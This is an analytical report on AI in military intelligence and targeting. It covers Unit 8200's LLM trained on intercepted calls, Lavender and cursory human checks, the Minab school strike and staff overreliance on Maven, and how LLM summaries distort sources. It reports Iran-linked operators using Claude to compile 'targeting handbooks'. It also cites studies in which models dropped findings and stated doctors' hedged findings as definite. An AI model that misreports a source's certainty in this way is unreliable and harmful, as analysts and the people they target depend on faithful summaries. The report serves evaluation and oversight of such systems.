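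The investigation's main finding was a larger project, an LLM that Unit 8200 was building itself and training on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. Three Israeli security sources confirmed this. One source said the training text contained 100 billion words of Arabic. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had been deployed.

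In a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's lead, said his team had initially imagined AI agents that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict "who the next terrorist will be". The army had first wanted to use an existing model, but OpenAI refused to let the unit install its model on an internal, offline system, and the models then available handled formal written Arabic but not the dialects people speak on the phone. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, reservists from technology companies brought expertise the unit had lacked.

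Spoken dialect is scarce on the internet, so even calls with no intelligence value could help a model learn how people talk. A source gave the example of someone telling a friend that they are waiting outside the school. Unit 8200 therefore had a reason to keep the conversations of people it did not suspect of anything.

The sources expected the finished tool to "answer questions" about individuals. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project as reservists. He said officers could ask such a system whether two people had ever met, but warned that these models often produce answers that make no sense.

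The risk of asking that question depends on how the system answers it. With retrieval, the software would look for a record of the meeting and could show it to the officer. Without retrieval, the LLM would answer from statistical patterns learned from millions of conversations. It might generate "yes" because the two men have common names, come from the same village and resemble other people who met, and the officer would have no recording to check. The published account does not establish which design Unit 8200 chose.

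Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that, in the West Bank, they were less worried about the tools' accuracy than about the number of arrests they made possible. Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention without charge or trial for renewable six-month terms, and several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough. One said that a division commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month. Under those conditions, even an accurate tool could do harm, because someone trying to meet a quota could find something suspicious in almost anyone's calls.

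The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information. It said only that professionals lead a "rigorous process" whenever it uses technological tools, which neither confirms nor denies that the LLM exists. But not all the evidence for the project is anonymous, since Sayedoff had described it in public and Goshen had confirmed that his employees took part. The figure of 100 billion words, however, comes from one unnamed person.

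### Intercepted calls in Microsoft's cloud

Five months later the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored much of its material, including recordings of Palestinians' calls, on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the reporting drew on leaked Microsoft files and people from the unit. Israel had long intercepted calls in the occupied territories, but the new archive let officers play back the conversations of many more ordinary civilians. Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped prepare deadly airstrikes.

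Dutch News reports that the archive held 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. That conversion implies 128 kilobits per second, which is closer to the rate of a music file than a mobile call. The archive could contain several times more hours if the files were compressed phone calls, or far fewer if much of it was not audio. At 200 million hours, one person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear it all. Software must therefore choose almost everything that a human analyst listens to.

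Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports, citing press investigations, that the army transcribes and translates the intercepts, then cross-checks them with its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. If so, a mistranslated call could affect a decision to strike, although "cross-check" could mean anything from confirming an address to raising a person's score.

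On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review of its customer, the Israeli defence ministry, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, the company's president told employees that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

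Microsoft's admission strongly confirms a small part of the story. It is more credible because the company had little to gain from agreeing that a customer might have broken its rules. But Microsoft's investigators looked only at the company's own records, such as accounts and emails, and never opened the customer's files. Billing records can show how much storage a unit bought and where, but not whose calls were stored or whether an officer used one to plan a strike. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

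The withdrawal may not have changed the surveillance much. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the newspaper.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* later reported that Covington had finished its work and that its factual findings had not changed. Microsoft still provides the ministry with cloud and AI services, including language translation. Its terms require customers to keep human oversight of AI, but Microsoft will struggle to check whether they do because it cannot look at their files.

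### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, before either of these investigations, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the most detailed account so far of how officers reviewed suspects selected by a machine. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he described Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Mezha distinguishes Lavender from the Gospel, a system for marking buildings that journalists had revealed in 2023.

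Lavender, as the officers described it, resembles the scoring step above. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports, quoting the original article, that someone with several incriminating features gets a high rating and so automatically becomes a potential target. According to Common Dreams, the system marked 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, when the army "almost completely relied" on it.

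The 37,000 figure is the number of people Lavender marked, not the number the army attacked. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, relays a claim that the army used the tool to order strikes on "thousands" of targets, but nobody has published how many of the 37,000 were among them.

Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham's statement that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. International Business Times UK attributes the figure to internal checks and gives it as "at least" 10% with no apparent association with Hamas. If the rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed in error. The army judged errors by its own view of who belonged to an armed group, so someone with a narrower definition would count more of them.

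One officer, whom Abraham calls "B.", said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was male. Abraham also reported that the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring officers to check why Lavender had listed someone or look at the raw intelligence. At 20 seconds each, ten officers could review all 37,000 names in three working days.

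B. also explained why this check missed so much. Lavender recognised suspects partly by their phones. If a suspect had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", B. told Abraham, the army would bomb that person at home with his family. He said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. In each of his examples the wrong person is male, so confirming that the target was a man would not have caught the error. Spending more time on that check would not have helped either, because the officer needed to find out who was carrying the phone that day.

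B. said that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval, but he also said that permission to bomb depended on an examination of collateral damage, the likely harm to people and buildings nearby. The 20 seconds are therefore the time he took to accept that a person was a militant, and the whole process before a strike may have taken much longer. Press summaries often omit the later examination, but it would not have corrected a mistaken identity because it starts from the assumption that the intended target is the right person.

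The army disputed the account. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army's position is that the computer output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, the army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Nover notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

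Some of this disagreement could be about words. A newspaper could reasonably use "AI" for a database that combines records on suspected militants and ranks them by how many features they share. But the two sides contradict each other about the rules. The officers described an approval to adopt the list without a thorough check, while the army described a duty to make one. A dated copy of the order would settle what the rules were in the first weeks of the war, but it would not show how long officers spent on their checks.

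Later coverage has added less confirmation than the number of articles suggests. Mezha wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the story, but the Guardian relied on the same officers' testimony, which Abraham had shared with it before publication. The 2025 article on Unit 8200 repeats the 10% error rate and the phrase "rubber stamp" from that earlier work. This circular reporting could easily lead a reader to believe that a dozen outlets had found the same error rate, when the figure comes from one set of interviews.

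It now seems almost certain that Lavender exists, since the army has described the system in its own terms. The accounts of superficial checks are credible because several officers gave them and some described their own conduct. The exact figures are less certain, because the army has not published the internal check behind the 10% figure and nobody outside the army has timed a review.

### Patents, procurement and company logs

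Chinese officers seldom talk to foreign journalists, so researchers rely on documents. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined Chinese patents, procurement records, military newspapers and academic papers. She concludes that China's armed forces have designed intelligence methods that use generative AI and have "likely" bought generative AI tools for intelligence work.

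In December 2024, a state-owned defence institute filed a patent application that proposes training a military LLM on informants' reports, intercepted signals, satellite imagery, technical data and public sources. The applicants claimed it could support every phase of intelligence work. Other patent applications cover satellite images and drafting reports from public material. A Chinese contractor also says it has supplied the military with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM.

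A patent application shows what engineers thought worth protecting, but not whether anyone built the system or whether analysts trust it. A purchase is better evidence of use, though an army may never use software it has bought. Haver did not test any of the technical claims and warns that developers and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

Chinese researchers are sometimes franker in their papers than vendors are in their sales material. In June 2024 researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting Llama, Meta's LLM, for military work with public sources. They argued that such models could help commanders, but that current LLMs invented too much to be used directly. Another group at the academy warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Chinese military researchers evidently worry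 about some of the same errors as their Western counterparts, though the papers don't show whether units changed anything as a result.

Other evidence about China is second-hand. OODA Loop's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that researchers had trained domestic military systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Systems trained this way can inherit those models' mistakes. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Chinese firm claimed to have tracked more than 100 American warships by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications, but tracking ships from open data doesn't require that, so their doubts don't address much of the firm's claim.

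NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven, and Ukraine's defence ministry has described software that spots Russian vehicles in drone video. Like the Pentagon's statements, these announcements show that the systems exist but reveal little about how carefully people check their output.

AI companies can provide another kind of evidence because they can examine how people use their models. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reported that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. Ceder's *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (2026) reported that the user gathered public information about the forces and had Claude compile it into what Anthropic called "targeting handbooks". Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities.

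Anthropic can see what the user requested and what Claude produced, which is more than a patent or a former officer's memory can show, but it can't see what happens after the user copies the answer somewhere else. According to National Herald's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*, the company told reporters it was unclear whether the material had contributed to any Iranian operation. Iran attacked American naval facilities in the Gulf in the same period, but that doesn't show that anyone involved had read the handbooks.

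Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes a China-based user who claimed to be a defence intelligence writer leading a team of three. This person used Claude to collect public information on foreign directed-energy weapons and to draft Chinese-language briefings for senior leaders, including a 23-page report. Haver had inferred from documents that Chinese military intelligence wanted LLMs for this sort of work, and this user seems to have been doing it, though the job title is only what the user told Claude.

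The report also describes Russian-speaking hackers who used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Their main targets included Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse, so they cannot show how common such work is. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches offenders, and it cannot report the ones it missed.

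### How far to trust an unnamed officer

A single honest witness can establish that something happened. If one officer approved strikes after 20 seconds, the army's process allowed it at least once, whatever its directives required. But six officers' accounts can't establish what a typical review was like, because six is a small sample of an unknown number and the officers did not come forward at random. An officer who spent an hour on each file and had no misgivings would have little reason to call a reporter.

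Suppose 200 officers reviewed targets and only ten rushed. If those ten were the most troubled, and six of them were the only officers who talked to reporters, every interview would describe cursory reviews, although 95% of the officers had worked carefully. The interviews would sound the same if all 200 had rushed. More interviews would help only if reporters could find officers who had not volunteered, which is difficult when talking may be a crime.

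Motives can bias the testimony in either direction. An officer who opposes the war may exaggerate the carelessness, while one who took part in it may prefer to blame a machine, or superiors who told him to trust it. But B. was also describing his own failure to check, and people do not often invent stories that make them look worse. The army has legal and diplomatic reasons to describe its process as rigorous, and its spokespeople may know only the written procedure.

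Leaked files avoid some of these problems because people created them for another purpose, before there was a story. They are still selective, since the leaker chooses what to copy. The Microsoft case was a useful test because a company with an interest in disproving the reporting compared part of it with its own records, and that part held up. This is some reason to trust the Guardian's and +972's reporters, who had worked together on both stories, but it cannot confirm the figures for Lavender, which depend on different sources and on records that only the Israeli army holds.

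## The Minab school strike as an investigated failure

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American records still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, which it had been about a decade earlier. The evidence is better than for Lavender in one respect, because the Pentagon investigated the strike and officials involved have described the findings to reporters. But they spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released the report.

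### The morning of the strike

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, is the fullest public account of the morning. The Associated Press based it on video, satellite images, human rights reports and interviews. Saturday is a school day in Iran. When news came that bombs had begun falling on Tehran around 9:40, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools were closing nationwide. The strike came at about 10:45, according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer in March, while children were still waiting for their parents. Some pupils had fathers at the Guard base next door and others just lived nearby, but all were civilians.

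Early reports put the death toll between 150 and nearly 200. The best count comes from Airwars, a London research group that spent months matching names to victims. It identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and puts the total between 157 and 168. AP found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many struck the school. Officials involved in the inquiry say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school.

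Evidence independent of those officials also indicates that the missiles were American. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump nevertheless told reporters months later, "I don't think it was us."

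### An inquiry without a report

Cooper ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and Central Command was still reviewing it in June. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the findings published. The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

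By mid-October the Pentagon had still published nothing. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers had told staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, but had not set a date. The report does not appear to have been released since. The investigation is officially ongoing, but officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, a period that might not begin while the investigation is officially open.

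The Pentagon has been quicker before. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Army has also given families its report on an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. AP obtained that report on 2 December, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The report is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 pages blanked out.

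Outsiders can check the satellite images, missile fragments and names of the dead from Minab, but not what happened inside Central Command, including how far staff relied on AI. Nearly all the information about events inside the command comes from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials, which the Los Angeles Times carried and many other outlets summarised. Many of the articles about overreliance on AI may therefore rest on the same few interviews. An unnamed official also told AP about an analyst's missed discovery, so that part is somewhat better supported, unless the same official spoke to both AP and Bloomberg.

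### From an old record to a recommended target

The military classification was probably correct when first entered, because the school building had once belonged to the Guard base beside it. A fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). The newspaper also reported the military's preliminary finding in March that the strike relied on old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed the building as part of the base.

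The Los Angeles Times reports that walls and separate entrances appear complete in commercial satellite images by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. AP assessed that the school still lay within the same outer wall as the base. Someone glancing at a wide image might therefore have seen a single installation, much like the hypothetical compound with a clinic by its gate.

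In 2019 an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the remarks never reached commanders. AP's official says the analyst identified the building as a school, while Bloomberg's sources mostly describe remarks about changes at the site. A note about a new wall would only have given later readers a reason to look again, whereas the word "school" should have stopped them.

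Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without updating the database. None of those reviews took place under wartime deadlines. The underlying system depends heavily on manual data entry. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Modernized Integrated Database dates from the 1980s, its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Congress's audit office flagged the deficiencies in 2020.

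The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Doctrine requires imagery no older than 90 or 180 days for a damage estimate. Staff may have broken that rule, or they may have used newer pictures for the damage estimate and the old one to identify the building. But the picture's age can't fully explain the mistake, because a picture from 2019 would already have shown the walls and probably the football pitch. Even a photograph taken the day before would not have helped someone checking only that the building still stood at the recorded coordinates.

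In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and officials say this left less time to finalise targets. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as one of the targets recommended for the first day. It is unclear from this account whether software or people ranked it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

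A Guard naval facility would have fit the operation's objectives very well. The officials said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but that doesn't show how long anyone later spent on the school's file. It is also unclear whether the intelligence agencies vetted the site, but if they did, they missed the school too. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign.

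Civilian harm mitigation staff did not review it either. These specialists map where civilians are and propose less harmful ways to strike. Crootof (2026) reports in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Biden administration created about 166 such posts. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Bloomberg attributes these numbers to people with direct knowledge, and Air Force Times gives similar ones from Politico. Officials in the inquiry blamed the missing review partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to keep the group out of planning. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

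The cuts also stopped work on the no-strike lists, according to Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm at the Pentagon. He told AP that people there knew before the cuts that the list was out of date. The cuts therefore removed some of the people trying to fix it.

### What staff expected of Maven

According to officials, the inquiry's main finding about AI is that some people at Central Command mistakenly believed Maven would flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not say why those people believed this.

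A user could reasonably assume that Maven compares its data sources, since it combines more than 150 of them on one screen. If the software displays a site without a warning, the user can't tell from that alone whether it checked the record and found nothing wrong or never checked it. After a few hundred sites without warnings, a busy targeteer might well treat the absence of a warning as approval.

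Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. Palantir may therefore be right about who had the duty to check the data, even if the officials are also right that some users thought the software was doing it.

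Palantir's later changes to Maven support the officials' account. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike the company added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inaccuracies people may have missed. If these functions were new, some staff had been relying on a check that Maven did not yet perform. Their addition also means that the check was technically possible. Palantir might have built it earlier if the Pentagon had asked, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

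It is unclear how many people "some personnel" refers to, and nobody has said publicly whether any of them handled the Minab file. The officials also refer to Maven's AI in general, which includes image recognition, ranking and large language models (LLMs), so their account is not evidence that Claude or any other LLM misread a document about the school.

### Would the strike have happened anyway?

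The argument over blame started within days of the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed those who study satellite photos and build target lists. Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. Officials in the inquiry list overreliance on AI among the causes, and Defense One (2026) concluded from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. One way to compare these explanations is to remove one factor at a time and ask whether the missiles would still have hit the school.

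A correct database entry would almost certainly have kept the school off the target list. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site if anyone had identified it as a school. Removing it might not have saved every child, because the attack also hit other buildings in the compound, which could have remained targets. But planners would then have had to estimate the damage to a school next door, and might have chosen smaller weapons or a time when the school was empty.

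The database error is therefore the best explanation of how the school became a target, but it doesn't explain as well why nobody caught the mistake in February. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers commonly check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare old and new images pixel by pixel. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab.

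Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have found the school, and Reuters did find it in Iranian business listings. He may be right about a system designed for that job. But Central Command already had a lot of AI in February, and it did not catch the mistake. Finding a school that people already know to look for is also much easier than picking it out of a thousand sites without raising hundreds of false alarms.

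Crootof accepts that bad data probably led to the strike, but she holds the institution responsible for letting its targeting rely on such data. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. She would expect more mistakes of the same kind if the Pentagon had removed the AI and kept the rest of the process. Her argument is persuasive, but it does not fully clear the software, because the process also included deciding which checks to leave to Maven and telling staff what it could not do.

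Without Maven, planners would have received the same outdated record through older software. The strike would probably still have happened, unless slower work had produced a shorter target list that left out the Minab site. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's statement that the opening attack was nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. But even if planners could have managed only 100 targets, the Minab site might have been among them, because the Guard's navy was a priority.

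The result could have been different if staff had still used Maven but known that it was not checking for stale records. They would have had a reason to open the pictures themselves, and anyone who looked carefully could easily have recognised the school. This is the best case for the overreliance explanation, but it assumes that staff would have had time to look and that looking was part of somebody's job.

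More time alone would not have been enough. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and several peacetime reviews had not corrected it. An extra week would have helped only if someone had used it for a check that earlier reviewers had not made, such as comparing the site with its appearance in 2012. The order for speed made such a check less likely, so it probably contributed, but on its own it is the weakest of the three explanations.

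A civilian harm review had a better chance of catching the error, because its reviewers first ask where civilians are and do not depend on the target's file. If Central Command had given its team a 60-hour week to review 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent 36 minutes on each, and one person less than four. Half an hour is enough time to notice a football pitch beside a supposed naval facility. But the team might have found nothing if it had relied on the same outdated no-strike list, and the reporting does not show whether its checks would have been enough.

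These explanations overlap, and all may be partly true. The main gap is what reviewers did with the school's file in the two days before the strike. If someone opened a recent picture and did not recognise a school, the failure was mostly human. If nobody opened one because Maven had shown no warning, overreliance is the better explanation. If reviewers knew they should look but had no time, the deadline deserves more of the blame. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the unpublished report may well contain the answer.

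### What a single strike can prove

The Minab strike alone shows that having a human in the loop does not guarantee that anyone has checked what a building is, and that putting 150 data sources on one screen does not guarantee that anyone has compared them. An error that had been visible in satellite pictures for about nine years passed through a process that traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and a commander.

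But one strike can't show how often such errors happen. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and nobody outside the military has checked the rest. Minab became known because the building was full of children. If the missiles had arrived at night, they would have destroyed an almost empty school, and if the outdated record had concerned a warehouse, the mistake might never have been discovered. An early count by Human Rights Activists News Agency, cited by ProPublica, found that the campaign had killed more than 1,200 civilians, including nearly 200 children, and most of those deaths have received much less scrutiny.

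The case also can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. Similar problems existed before Project Maven began in 2017. In October 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Judging the software's effect would require the rate of mistaken strikes with and without it, as well as the number of strikes.

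Even if each strike is less likely to go wrong, total errors can rise if there are enough additional strikes. Suppose an older process made one serious error in every 500 targets and handled 100 targets a day, or one error every five days. A new process that made one error in 2,000 targets but handled 1,000 a day would make one every two days. Civilians would suffer two and a half times as many errors, even though the error rate had fallen by three-quarters. Albergotti, who thinks AI could make targeting more careful, acknowledges the possibility of deadly errors at scale.

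### Changes to Maven and target review

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to the Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person who described Palantir's new functions said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

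These changes fairly directly address what went wrong at Minab. A comparison with public sources could have found the business listing, and a stricter refresh might have led someone to look at the playground. But *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, 72news.ru's Russian summary of the same Bloomberg story, reports that some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of a repeat is still high. There are good reasons to take the warning seriously.

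Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the site from a list, the old record will remain in the database until someone changes it separately, and a planner using other software may later find it. Something similar happened in 2019, when an analyst noticed the problem but recorded it in the wrong place.

Staffing is another reason. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Central Command hosted a symposium on civilian harm in October 2026, but none of the reported changes restores the nine posts it lost.

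The new warnings could also increase the reliance on Maven that the inquiry criticised. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and Maven flags eight of them along with 50 legitimate targets. Reviewers who examine all 58 warnings carefully will save eight sites, which is a large improvement. The other two will be among the 942 targets without a warning, which reviewers will have more reason to trust than they did in February. Nobody has published how many sites the new functions miss.

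## Tests of models on summaries and images

To learn how many sites a warning function misses, testers have to run it on cases whose answers they already know. Researchers test LLMs in much the same way, by comparing a model's summary with the original document and counting the errors. This yields error rates, which official statements and interviews mostly lack. But nearly all the public tests use medical notes, scientific papers or policy reports, because outsiders can't get classified files. These tests are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes an analyst will see than to how often they will occur.

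### Five ways a summary can fail

Suppose an analyst has this short report on the hypothetical compound with a clinic by its gate:

> On 3 March a mechanic with a good reporting record saw twelve long crates enter the shed. On 9 March a second informant, of unknown reliability, said the crates may contain rockets. Imagery from 10 March shows six trucks in the yard and families queueing at the small building by the gate. The shed is likely a supply depot. Analysts have low confidence in that judgement because it depends mostly on the mechanic.

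An LLM could spoil it in at least five ways.

| Failure | Sentence in the summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Imagery shows a launcher in the yard." | The report mentions only trucks. |
| Omitted fact | "Imagery shows six trucks in the yard." | The families have disappeared. |
| Lost doubt | "An informant said the crates contain rockets." | The word "may" and the unknown reliability are missing. |
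| Merged sources | "A reliable informant saw crates of rockets enter the shed." | The mechanic saw crates, and somebody else mentioned rockets. |
| Overgeneralisation | "The shed receives regular deliveries." | The report describes one delivery. |

A reviewer with the report open would quickly find the invented launcher. The merged sentence is harder to catch because each half has a source. The omission may be the hardest to catch because everything the sentence does say is true.

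Researchers use "faithfulness" for the degree to which a summary contains only what its sources support and preserves their stated uncertainty. They usually measure omission separately, because every summary leaves something out and someone must decide what was important. Omitting the number of trucks would do little harm here, but omitting any mention of the families could get them killed. A faithful summary also repeats any errors in its sources, which matters a great deal for targeting. A perfectly faithful summary of the outdated Minab record would have described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

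### Directive 203 as a yardstick

American intelligence agencies had rules about expressing uncertainty long before they had LLMs. The main ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

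Several of the directive's nine "tradecraft standards" apply directly to summaries. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether the enemy might be deceiving them. They must separate what a source reported from what they assume or conclude. They must also consider other plausible explanations and acknowledge significant information that contradicts their judgement.

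For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

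If a summary changes "likely a supply depot" to "almost certainly a supply depot", the implied chance that the analysts are wrong falls from 20–45% to 1–5%. Only the qualifier has changed, and the sentence would still sound suitably cautious.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, for instance how many sources there are and how well the analysts understand the subject. Analysts can think a depot is likely but have low confidence in that estimate, as in the invented report. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and the National Intelligence University describes senior readers who were confused by sentences that combined the two. An LLM that shortens two sentences to "likely, with low confidence" would therefore break the rule, even though it kept both facts.

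Fixed terms are useful because people understand ordinary hedges differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes five people's ratings of how certain various sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. For "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", the ratings ranged from 45 to 65. Under Directive 203, 45 would be "roughly even chance" and 65 would be "likely".

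A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered note wherever a judgement depends on a particular source. A reader could use these notes to spot the merged sentence about rockets, but only by reading both reports behind it.

These rules contain no exemption for products drafted by software. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask researchers whether LLMs can comply. They call quick summaries of everything the agencies know about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore", but warn that the same input can produce different outputs and that an LLM may fabricate its sources. They also ask how anyone could verify that its summaries meet the directive.

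### How often doubt disappears

The test that comes closest to answering these questions uses hospital records. Doctors hedge much as intelligence analysts do, and "possible pneumonia" calls for a different response from "pneumonia". For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 places where a doctor had expressed some degree of certainty about a finding. They then asked three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) to summarise the documents for another clinician.

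With a plain request, the models' summaries kept only 50% to 55% of the findings. The models preserved the doctor's level of certainty for 43% to 46% of the findings they kept. They removed the qualifying words from another 38% to 42%, stating those findings as definite, and added too much hedging to only about 2%.

Du and colleagues also tried a longer instruction telling the models to rely only on the source and not turn hedged statements into definite ones. This helped a lot but did not solve the problem.

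| Model | Findings kept (plain / longer instruction) | Certainty preserved, of those kept | Stated as definite, of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% / 68% | 43% / 63% | 42% / 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% / 62% | 46% / 63% | 38% / 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% / 59% | 44% / 56% | 38% / 29% |

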